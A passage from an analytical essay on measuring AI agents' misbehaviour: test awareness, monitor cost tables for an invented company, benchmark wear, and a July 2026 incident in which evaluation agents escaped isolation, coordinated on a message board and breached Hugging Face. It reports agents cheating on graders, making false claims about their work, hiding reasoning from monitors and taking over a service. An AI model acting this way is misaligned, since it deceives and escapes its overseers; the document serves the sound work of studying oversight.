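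For the simulated Codex tasks, the formula does limit how far test awareness could have lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's 54,218 tasks and 73 of Sol's. Astra mentioned a test in 9.6% of tasks, so even if it never misbehaved in those, its rate in the remaining tasks would be only about a tenth higher than its overall rate. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. By the same reasoning, the true rate in Apollo's environments could be twice the measured one, because about half the samples at maximum effort showed awareness of being tested.

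Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. In one task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs in which Astra mentioned being tested probably can't explain so large a difference on their own. If Astra mentioned a test in half of its runs and was as dishonest as Sol in the others, its rate would have been about 18% instead of 0.17%. Astra could have recognised other tests without saying so, which could explain the rest of the difference, but three days of testing were too short to find out.

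A better way to answer the objection is to change a model's awareness that it is being tested and see how it behaves. Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, which quotes the system card, the model became modestly more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from the business deploying it, with limited effects on other tests. Anthropic notes that asking "is this a test?" may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the habit would protect real users too. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports the same pattern, with limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Anthropic likewise judged in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 that awareness had "only modest behavioral effects".

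These results weakly support the objection. Suppressing the signals in Opus 4.6 made it mention tests less often but had little effect on its unspoken awareness of them. A small change in behaviour could therefore mean either that awareness doesn't matter or that the model was still aware. The published experiments on other models also conflict. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which doing so had at most small effects on the answers of openly available reasoning models.

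The clearest sign of an effect comes from a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). Models were given one task that offers a forbidden shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With that line, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls the findings very tentative. On peralice's own benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5, but it seemed to exploit weak graders and make false claims about its work just as often. This would fit a model that has become better at spotting traps without becoming more honest.

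Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that OpenAI relies on. They compared how well six models, acting as agents, respected warnings, such as a message denying access, in a test and in similar situations during real use of Codex. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs but only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

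Models' success rate varied with what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because they took the warning for part of an attack. The study only matched tests with roughly similar real cases, and the situations that led to a wrong guess may have been harder in other ways. But the direction of the error was the same for all six models, so an overseer who assumes that models behave better in tests will sometimes adjust a score in the wrong direction.

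### What gaming does to the company's figures

Now suppose that half of the company's 20 weekly incidents are of a kind that none of its five monitors can detect. This could happen if all five rely on the agent's reasoning and the agent leaves nothing suspicious in it. Each monitor still catches 80% of the other ten incidents, independently of the other monitors.

| | No gaming | Gaming hides half |
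|---|---|---|
| Incidents caught by one monitor | 16 | 8 |
| Incidents caught by five, any alert counts | 20 | 10 |
| False alerts a week from five | 24,750 | 24,750 |
| Weekly cost of five | $348,000 | $348,000 |
| Cost per additional catch, any alert counts | $69,500 | $139,000 |
| Cost per additional catch, majority rule | $10,600 | $21,100 |

The false alerts stay the same because the harmless runs haven't changed. Each additional catch costs twice as much, since four more monitors now find two more incidents instead of four. With the any-alert rule, a second monitor is still worth buying, because it costs $43,600 per additional catch and an undetected incident costs $50,000. It stops being worthwhile once gaming hides more than about 56% of incidents.

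Adding more monitors of the same kind will not find the ten hidden incidents, which cost the company $500,000 a week. A monitor that uses different evidence, such as a comparison of customers' files before and after each run, could find some of them. With the usual number of false alarms, it would cost about $70,000 a week, so it would pay for itself if it caught only 14% of them. That rate would look very poor next to a monitor that catches 80% of planted incidents.

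The company's usual test won't detect the gaming, because its planted incidents don't reproduce it. The monitor will still flag 80 of 100 planted incidents. In real use, the company will find eight incidents a week among the alerts, divide by 80% and conclude that its agents cause ten. It will believe that it misses two incidents a week when it actually misses 12, and it won't be able to see the error in its own figures. If the gaming began partway through the year, the number of incidents found each week would drop from 16 to eight, and the managers would probably credit the developer with an improvement.

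METR has a similar worry about future models. It was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment were fairly easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. If later models show far fewer such faults, METR could become more concerned, since those models may have learned to evade detection. Either real improvement or evasion could therefore explain the low rates in Gray Swan's tests.

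Incidents that the company learns about in some other way are much more useful than reading runs at random. If its 20 reviewers did nothing but read random runs, they would find about one incident every ten weeks, which is too few to settle the question. But suppose customers report ten incidents over several months and the monitor flagged only four of them. If its detection rate were really 80%, the chance of it flagging four or fewer would be less than 1%. Customers mostly report obvious incidents, but missing that many of those would still be alarming.

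The company can also plant incidents that include attempts to avoid detection. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded and simulated incidents in which agents try to evade or disable them, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A monitor that passes such a test provides only limited reassurance, since agents may be easier to catch when they hide on instruction than when they hide unprompted. A failure is much more informative because it shows that the agent can avoid the monitor.

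### Measurements that nobody trains on

A held-out measurement is one that the developer doesn't use in training or in development decisions. In the earlier example of training against a monitor, the company couldn't tell whether its agent still caused 5.6 incidents a week or 10.4. A held-out monitor that catches 80% of every kind of incident would find about 4.5 a week in the first case and 8.3 in the second. The held-out monitor has to rely on different evidence from the first monitor, or it will miss the same kinds of incidents.

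Holding a monitor out of training limits how the company can use its findings. The company can restore a customer's files after an incident, but it can't give the run to the developer as a training example. It also has to avoid choosing between versions of the agent by their held-out results, or the winner's score will again make it look better than it is. A company with one good monitor may reasonably decide to train on its alerts and build another, since the training in this example prevented nearly half of the incidents even in the worse case.

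Developers already keep some tests out of training. OpenAI wrote its test of whether models respect warnings after it had finished training Astra. In that test, at maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI also tested whether models could be talked into giving harmful answers, and half of those prompts came from an attacking program it hadn't used to produce training data. Astra can't have learned these tests, which makes the improvement more convincing. But a model can still recognise a test it wasn't trained on. Hsu and Arnesen found very high rates of awareness on a test of respecting warnings.

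### Tests closer to real use

More realistic tests reduce models' awareness of being tested. Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of simulated Codex tasks, far less often than in Apollo's environments, although the Codex tasks were also much less provocative. In the original Codex records, which came from a mixture of models, the rate was 0.76%. When another model was asked to pick the real record from a pair, it wrongly chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time. With a perfect simulation, it would choose wrongly 50% of the time.

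This realism takes substantial resources. OpenAI needed records of real tasks, with enough of the surrounding files to rebuild the agent's workspace, and a model to imitate the responses of its tools. Because ordinary tasks rarely provoke serious misbehaviour, 54,218 of them produced only 34 serious flags for Astra. At the invented company's base rate, the same number of tasks would contain about one incident. According to Infobae, OpenAI also finds that each generation of models is better at noticing inconsistent tool responses, and that models can recognise even simulations based on real conversations. A simulator that works for current models may therefore need replacing for the next generation.

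Putting a model into limited real use avoids the need to imitate real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave a few employees a model built for very long tasks. The model misbehaved in new ways that the tests before release had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures and added monitoring of whole runs before letting people use the model again. Because failures in real use have real consequences, this approach suits settings where mistakes can be reversed.

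### Reading internal states and leaving reasoning alone

Examining a model's internal activity can reveal awareness of being tested that the model doesn't express. In its card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports significant rates of awareness that the model didn't always put into words, and introduces more detailed measurements of it. These methods aren't yet accurate enough to serve as alarms. If the scores follow bell curves of the same width, a probe that ranks 70% of pairs correctly would detect only about 18% of cases at a false alarm rate of 5%, and the company needs a rate of 0.5%. Probes are better suited to comparing sets of runs, for example to check whether a new test looks more artificial to the model than the previous one.

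Probes also require access to the model's internals. The invented company can run them on a model that anyone can download, but if it rents one from a developer, it has to rely on the developer's results. OpenAI warns that training a model against probes may teach it to evade them, just as training against its written reasoning may teach it to hide its actual reasoning. To keep a probe useful, a developer therefore has to keep it out of training and use it only for measurement.

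Keeping the model's reasoning away from the graders in training takes little computing, and OpenAI still aims to do so. But a grader given only the result will sometimes reward a cheat that the reasoning would have exposed. The developer can still have a separate monitor read the reasoning and use its alerts to repair faulty tasks. METR counts keeping the reasoning from graders among the OpenAI practices that helped reveal GPT-5.6 Sol's faults.

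Results from GPT-6 Astra suggest that this precaution isn't enough. OpenAI is fairly confident that its graders put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, yet that reasoning gives monitors less evidence of misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. Astra often writes less reasoning and can do much more without writing any. In one test, Astra wrote disproportionately little reasoning when told that a monitor would read it, and it occasionally escaped detection as a result. OpenAI is still investigating the causes and says that, if later models decline in the same way, it would soon be much less confident that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

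## Deciding which measurements to keep, add or retire

A monitor can stop being worth running because agents learn to evade it, a newer monitor catches the same incidents, or the decision it was meant to inform no longer comes up. The company therefore needs to review its evaluations and monitors regularly, and once a year is probably enough for most.

### Five questions about each measurement

1. Which decision can it change?
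2. Which result would change that decision?
3. What does it cost per year, including reviewers' time?
4. What has it caught that nothing else caught?
5. Does it show signs of wear?

The first consideration is which decision a measurement could change, because a result that can't change any decision has no value, as Manheim also points out in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*. The decision can be indirect. For example, planted incidents don't stop real ones, but they help the company choose its monitors.

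Before seeing any scores, managers should write down what score would delay the agent's release. If they can't name one, they will probably release the agent whatever it scores.

To answer the fourth question, the company has to record which monitors flagged each incident. For an evaluation, the question is whether it revealed a fault in a new version of the agent that no other evaluation revealed.

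*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, a 2026 essay on AI governance by Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, lists several signs that a benchmark is wearing out: scores suddenly approach the maximum, the best models all score nearly the same, scores rise without any improvement in real use, or test questions turn up in training data. For a monitor, the clearest sign is that it detects few of the incidents that customers report.

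### The company's five monitors after a year

The company and the records below are invented. The records assume that the company bought the four extra monitors, narrowed the fifth to a single rare event, and ran all five for a year. Monitors A, B and C read the agent's record, while D and E read the system logs. Each monitor costs $1.04 million a year to operate, plus $10 for every run that reviewers opened only because that monitor flagged it.

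| Monitor | Decision, and the result that changes it | Yearly cost | Incidents only it caught | Signs of wear | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Undo a run's changes if a reviewer confirms the alert | $1.14 million | 9 | None | Keep |
| B | Same as A | $1.14 million | 4 | None | Retire |
| C | Undo the changes and send the run to the developer for training if a reviewer confirms the alert | $1.44 million | 18, but only 2 in the last six months | Flagged 3 of the last 12 incidents that customers reported | Replace |
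| D | Restore customers' files if the logs show an unauthorised change | $1.54 million | 110 | None | Keep |
| E | Stop all agents if one has switched off a monitor | $1.06 million | 0 | None | Keep for now |

Monitor D is clearly worthwhile. At $50,000 per undetected incident, its 110 catches saved $5.5 million.

The company should retire one monitor at a time and recount before it considers the next, because two monitors may catch the same incidents. Neither A nor B caught enough incidents alone to pay for itself, but suppose both also caught the same 150 incidents, which no other monitor flagged. If the company retired both, it would miss 163 more incidents a year, at a cost of about $8.2 million. If it retired only B, it would miss four more and save $1.14 million, and A would then be the only monitor that catches those 150.

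Monitor C still flags 80% of planted incidents, but it flagged only 3 of the last 12 reported incidents, which is far too few to be bad luck. Training on C's alerts may explain the decline, so its replacement should be a monitor that uses different evidence and is kept out of training.

Retiring a monitor doesn't have to be final. If the company keeps B's software and the records of its runs, it can run B, for two cents a record, on every incident it later learns about in some other way. If B would have flagged many of them, the company can switch it back on.

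### Monitors for rare events

Monitor E has caught nothing, but this is very weak evidence against it. Suppose the managers expect an agent to switch off the monitoring once in ten years, causing a loss of $50 million, and expect E to catch 80% of such events in time to prevent the loss. E would then save $4 million a year on average, nearly four times its cost. Even if these estimates are right, there is a 92% chance that E will catch nothing in a given year and a 45% chance that it will catch nothing in ten years.

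E pays for itself if the event happens more often than about once in 38 years. The company would have to wait about 140 years without E detecting the event to conclude from that record alone, with 95% confidence, that the event is rarer than that. The decision therefore depends on the managers' estimates of how likely and how costly the event is.

This argument can justify almost any monitor, because someone can always imagine an expensive enough disaster. To guard against this, the company can at least require E to keep flagging planted incidents, and it can look for a cheaper way to run E. If only a tenth of the runs have the permissions needed to switch off a monitor, E could read just those runs, and its computing cost would fall to $104,000 a year. E would then be worth running even if the event were expected only once in 300 years.

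### How benchmarks wear out

Some benchmarks become less useful because models have been trained on them. Gasser and colleagues cite the GPT-4 technical report, in which OpenAI disclosed that several standard benchmarks had accidentally ended up in the model's training data. A higher score on such a benchmark could reflect either greater ability or prior exposure to the questions.

Other benchmarks have faults from the start that matter only as models improve. In 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair problems. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers independently checked each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found that 59.4% of the audited problems had serious faults in the tests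 or the description that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required specific details of how the program was written, so they rejected many working solutions.

OpenAI chose problems that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If no model can solve these 82, a model that solves half of the other 418 will fail 291 problems, and 28% of those failures will be due to faults in the benchmark. A model that solves 95% of the 418 will fail only about 103, and 80% of those failures will be due to faults. The benchmark can therefore be nearly useless for comparing strong models while still being useful for weak ones.

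An audit of failed problems can also miss tests that accept wrong solutions, because models will pass them and nobody will have a reason to look at them. An overseer should therefore check a sample of the passes too, especially in safety tests, where a false pass is usually more dangerous than a false failure.

The replacement for a faulty benchmark may also be faulty. SWE-bench Pro was meant to improve on SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI's audit found that about 30% of its 731 public tasks were broken, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*. That is nearly twice the 16% known to be broken in the older benchmark, though the older one may contain more faults among the 362 problems that weren't audited. Overly strict tests were again one of the four kinds of fault. A company should audit a sample of a new test before adopting it.

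Benchmarks outside coding have such problems too. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission review about 110 studies of benchmark failings published from 2014 to 2024, more than half of them in 2023 or later. They sort the failings into nine groups, including poor documentation, tests that don't measure what their developers claim, commercial incentives and gaming. They conclude that benchmarks should meet the same standards of transparency, fairness and explainability as AI systems.

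The review by Eriksson and colleagues shows which failings occur, but not how common they are. They found the studies by following citations from one critical paper, included only work that was mainly about problems with benchmarks, and generally left out papers that introduced new benchmarks.

Dropping even a bad test breaks the comparison with earlier models. If the invented company removes only the faulty tasks, it can recalculate old scores from the remaining ones without rerunning anything. On SWE-bench Verified, removing the 82 faulty problems would raise a model's score from 60% to 72% if it had solved 300 of the 500 problems and none of those were faulty. If the company replaces the whole test, it should run the old and new versions side by side on at least two versions of its agent. Otherwise it can't tell whether a lower score comes from a worse agent or a harder test.

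### Expiry dates and the case for measuring more

Gasser and colleagues think every metric becomes unreliable if there is enough pressure to do well on it, so overseers should plan for this instead of only replacing tests as they fail. They want every major evaluation to expire unless someone regularly shows that it still measures what it should. They also recommend using several measures that constrain one another, so that a model can't improve on one by getting worse at something nobody measures. They oppose combining these into a single score, because a model can become safer in one way and more dangerous in another while its average stays the same.

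One example is the Hubble Space Telescope, launched in 1990 with a mirror that was the wrong shape by about two microns. The mirror had passed tests before launch, but the test instruments were badly calibrated, and there was no effective independent check. More tests with the same instruments would presumably have produced the same wrong result.

Expiry dates would help the invented company because B would stop unless someone argued for keeping it, rather than run until someone argued against it. But a monitor like E could also stop, since its supporters have no catches to show. For rare-event monitors, the company should base renewal on how well they detect planted incidents and on a fresh estimate of the risk.

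Some metrics probably don't become less reliable over time, so the same expiry date wouldn't suit all of them. A log that records whether an agent deleted a database remains accurate as long as the agent can't alter it. A monitor may need checking every few months if the developer trains on its alerts, while one kept out of training can probably go longer.

The objection to single scores is weaker when all the measurements provide evidence about the same question. The company's likelihood ratio, for example, combines several monitors that all help show whether a run is an incident. Averaging a refusal test with a helpfulness test is much riskier, because it hides a trade-off that the managers should decide on.

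Companies can't retire some measurements because the law requires them. The European Union's AI Act requires incident reporting and post-sale monitoring for high-risk systems. According to Eriksson and colleagues, benchmarks will also help determine which general-purpose models count as posing a systemic risk under the Act. If a required test is no longer informative, the company still has to run it, but it can tell the regulator about the problem and give the result little weight in its own decisions.

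Others think the main problem is too little measurement. Gasser and colleagues themselves cite a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which found that monitoring after release is underdeveloped compared with testing before it. The terminology isn't settled either. NIST distinguishes six kinds of monitoring, including security, legal compliance and how people use the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between how systems perform in pre-release tests and how they behave in real use. METR wants AI companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against users' intentions,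 escaped from test environments or faked results.

Manheim argues that even bad evaluations provide some information and that the first data point is the most valuable. He thinks policymakers who wait for perfect tests will end up deciding without evidence. But he warns against simply trusting the scores.

Gasser and colleagues want more monitoring after release, and Manheim wants results to lead to action, but these positions are compatible. If the first data point is the most valuable, a company with five monitors for the same kind of incident should measure something else before it adds a sixth. The studies of overlap between benchmarks support this conclusion.

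Gasser and colleagues would probably let a worn-out test expire even if it had no replacement, while Manheim's argument supports keeping it and reporting its faults. Keeping it seems better if people know the rough size and direction of its error. If they don't, the test may do more harm than good, because a reassuring score can lead managers to release an agent they would otherwise have examined more closely.

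### Missed signals before the Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face tests both views. The attackers were OpenAI agents taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can exploit software weaknesses, and they were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another. About 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

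OpenAI's technical report, published in August, lists several earlier signals:

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use a message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission | In early July, the leaders responsible for incidents still didn't understand its significance |
| 27 June | A security tool reported suspicious network activity | Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and decided that they didn't need to stop the run |
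| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal service | Staff found that agents had taken control of the service, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI's monitors of agents' reasoning weren't running on these tests |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual activity | Staff investigated and found the connection to Hugging Face the next day |

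None of the alerts in this account went unread. On 27 June, staff read the alert and found the message board, but let the run continue. After the sighting in May, one team knew something that the people handling the July incident needed to know, but the information did not reach them. On 5 July, staff fixed the damaged service but did not recognise the wider problem.

OpenAI also lacked a signal because it hadn't extended the monitoring of its internal coding agents to these evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring of the kinds of behaviour that occurred in the incident while investigating it, and a monitor usually does better on a case its builders have already studied. For an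 alert to help, staff would also have had to respond differently than they did on 27 June.

The breach therefore supports the call for more measurement, but only where an existing kind of monitor wasn't running. It supports Manheim's point about action at least as strongly. A second security tool raising the same alert on 27 June would probably have made little difference, because staff already knew about the activity and underestimated it.

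Faults in ExploitGym also contributed to the attack. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. METR reports that the benchmark's creators estimate 30% to 40% of the targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Agents given impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat, which led many of them to the message board. A better model may be able to solve some of the 198, so removing them all would make the test less useful for measuring the strongest models. Still, auditing the tasks, as was done for SWE-bench Verified, might have removed much of the motive for the attack. This is a strong argument for reviewing old tests as well as adding new ones.

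Most of what is known about these signals comes from OpenAI. METR's investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July and excluded OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company, which may reveal more. Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. An outsider would need to know how many similar alerts in those weeks had turned out to be harmless to judge the 27 June decision fairly.

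Even complete records would have been hard to use. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of agents' runs, many of them millions of tokens long. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time.

OpenAI has since begun requiring that reasoning be monitored in all training and evaluations where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. It also now expects responders to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule answers the review's first two questions in advance by specifying the decision and the result that triggers it.

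If the invented company applied the same rule to all 5,016 weekly alerts from a single monitor, it would constantly interrupt harmless work. It could apply the rule to E, which adds only about 40 runs a week for reviewers to open. The company should also check whether any of its agents' work goes unmonitored. If nobody monitors the 50,000 runs a year that it uses to test new versions, having A and D read them would cost only $2,000 in computing, plus about $5,000 to review the false alarms.
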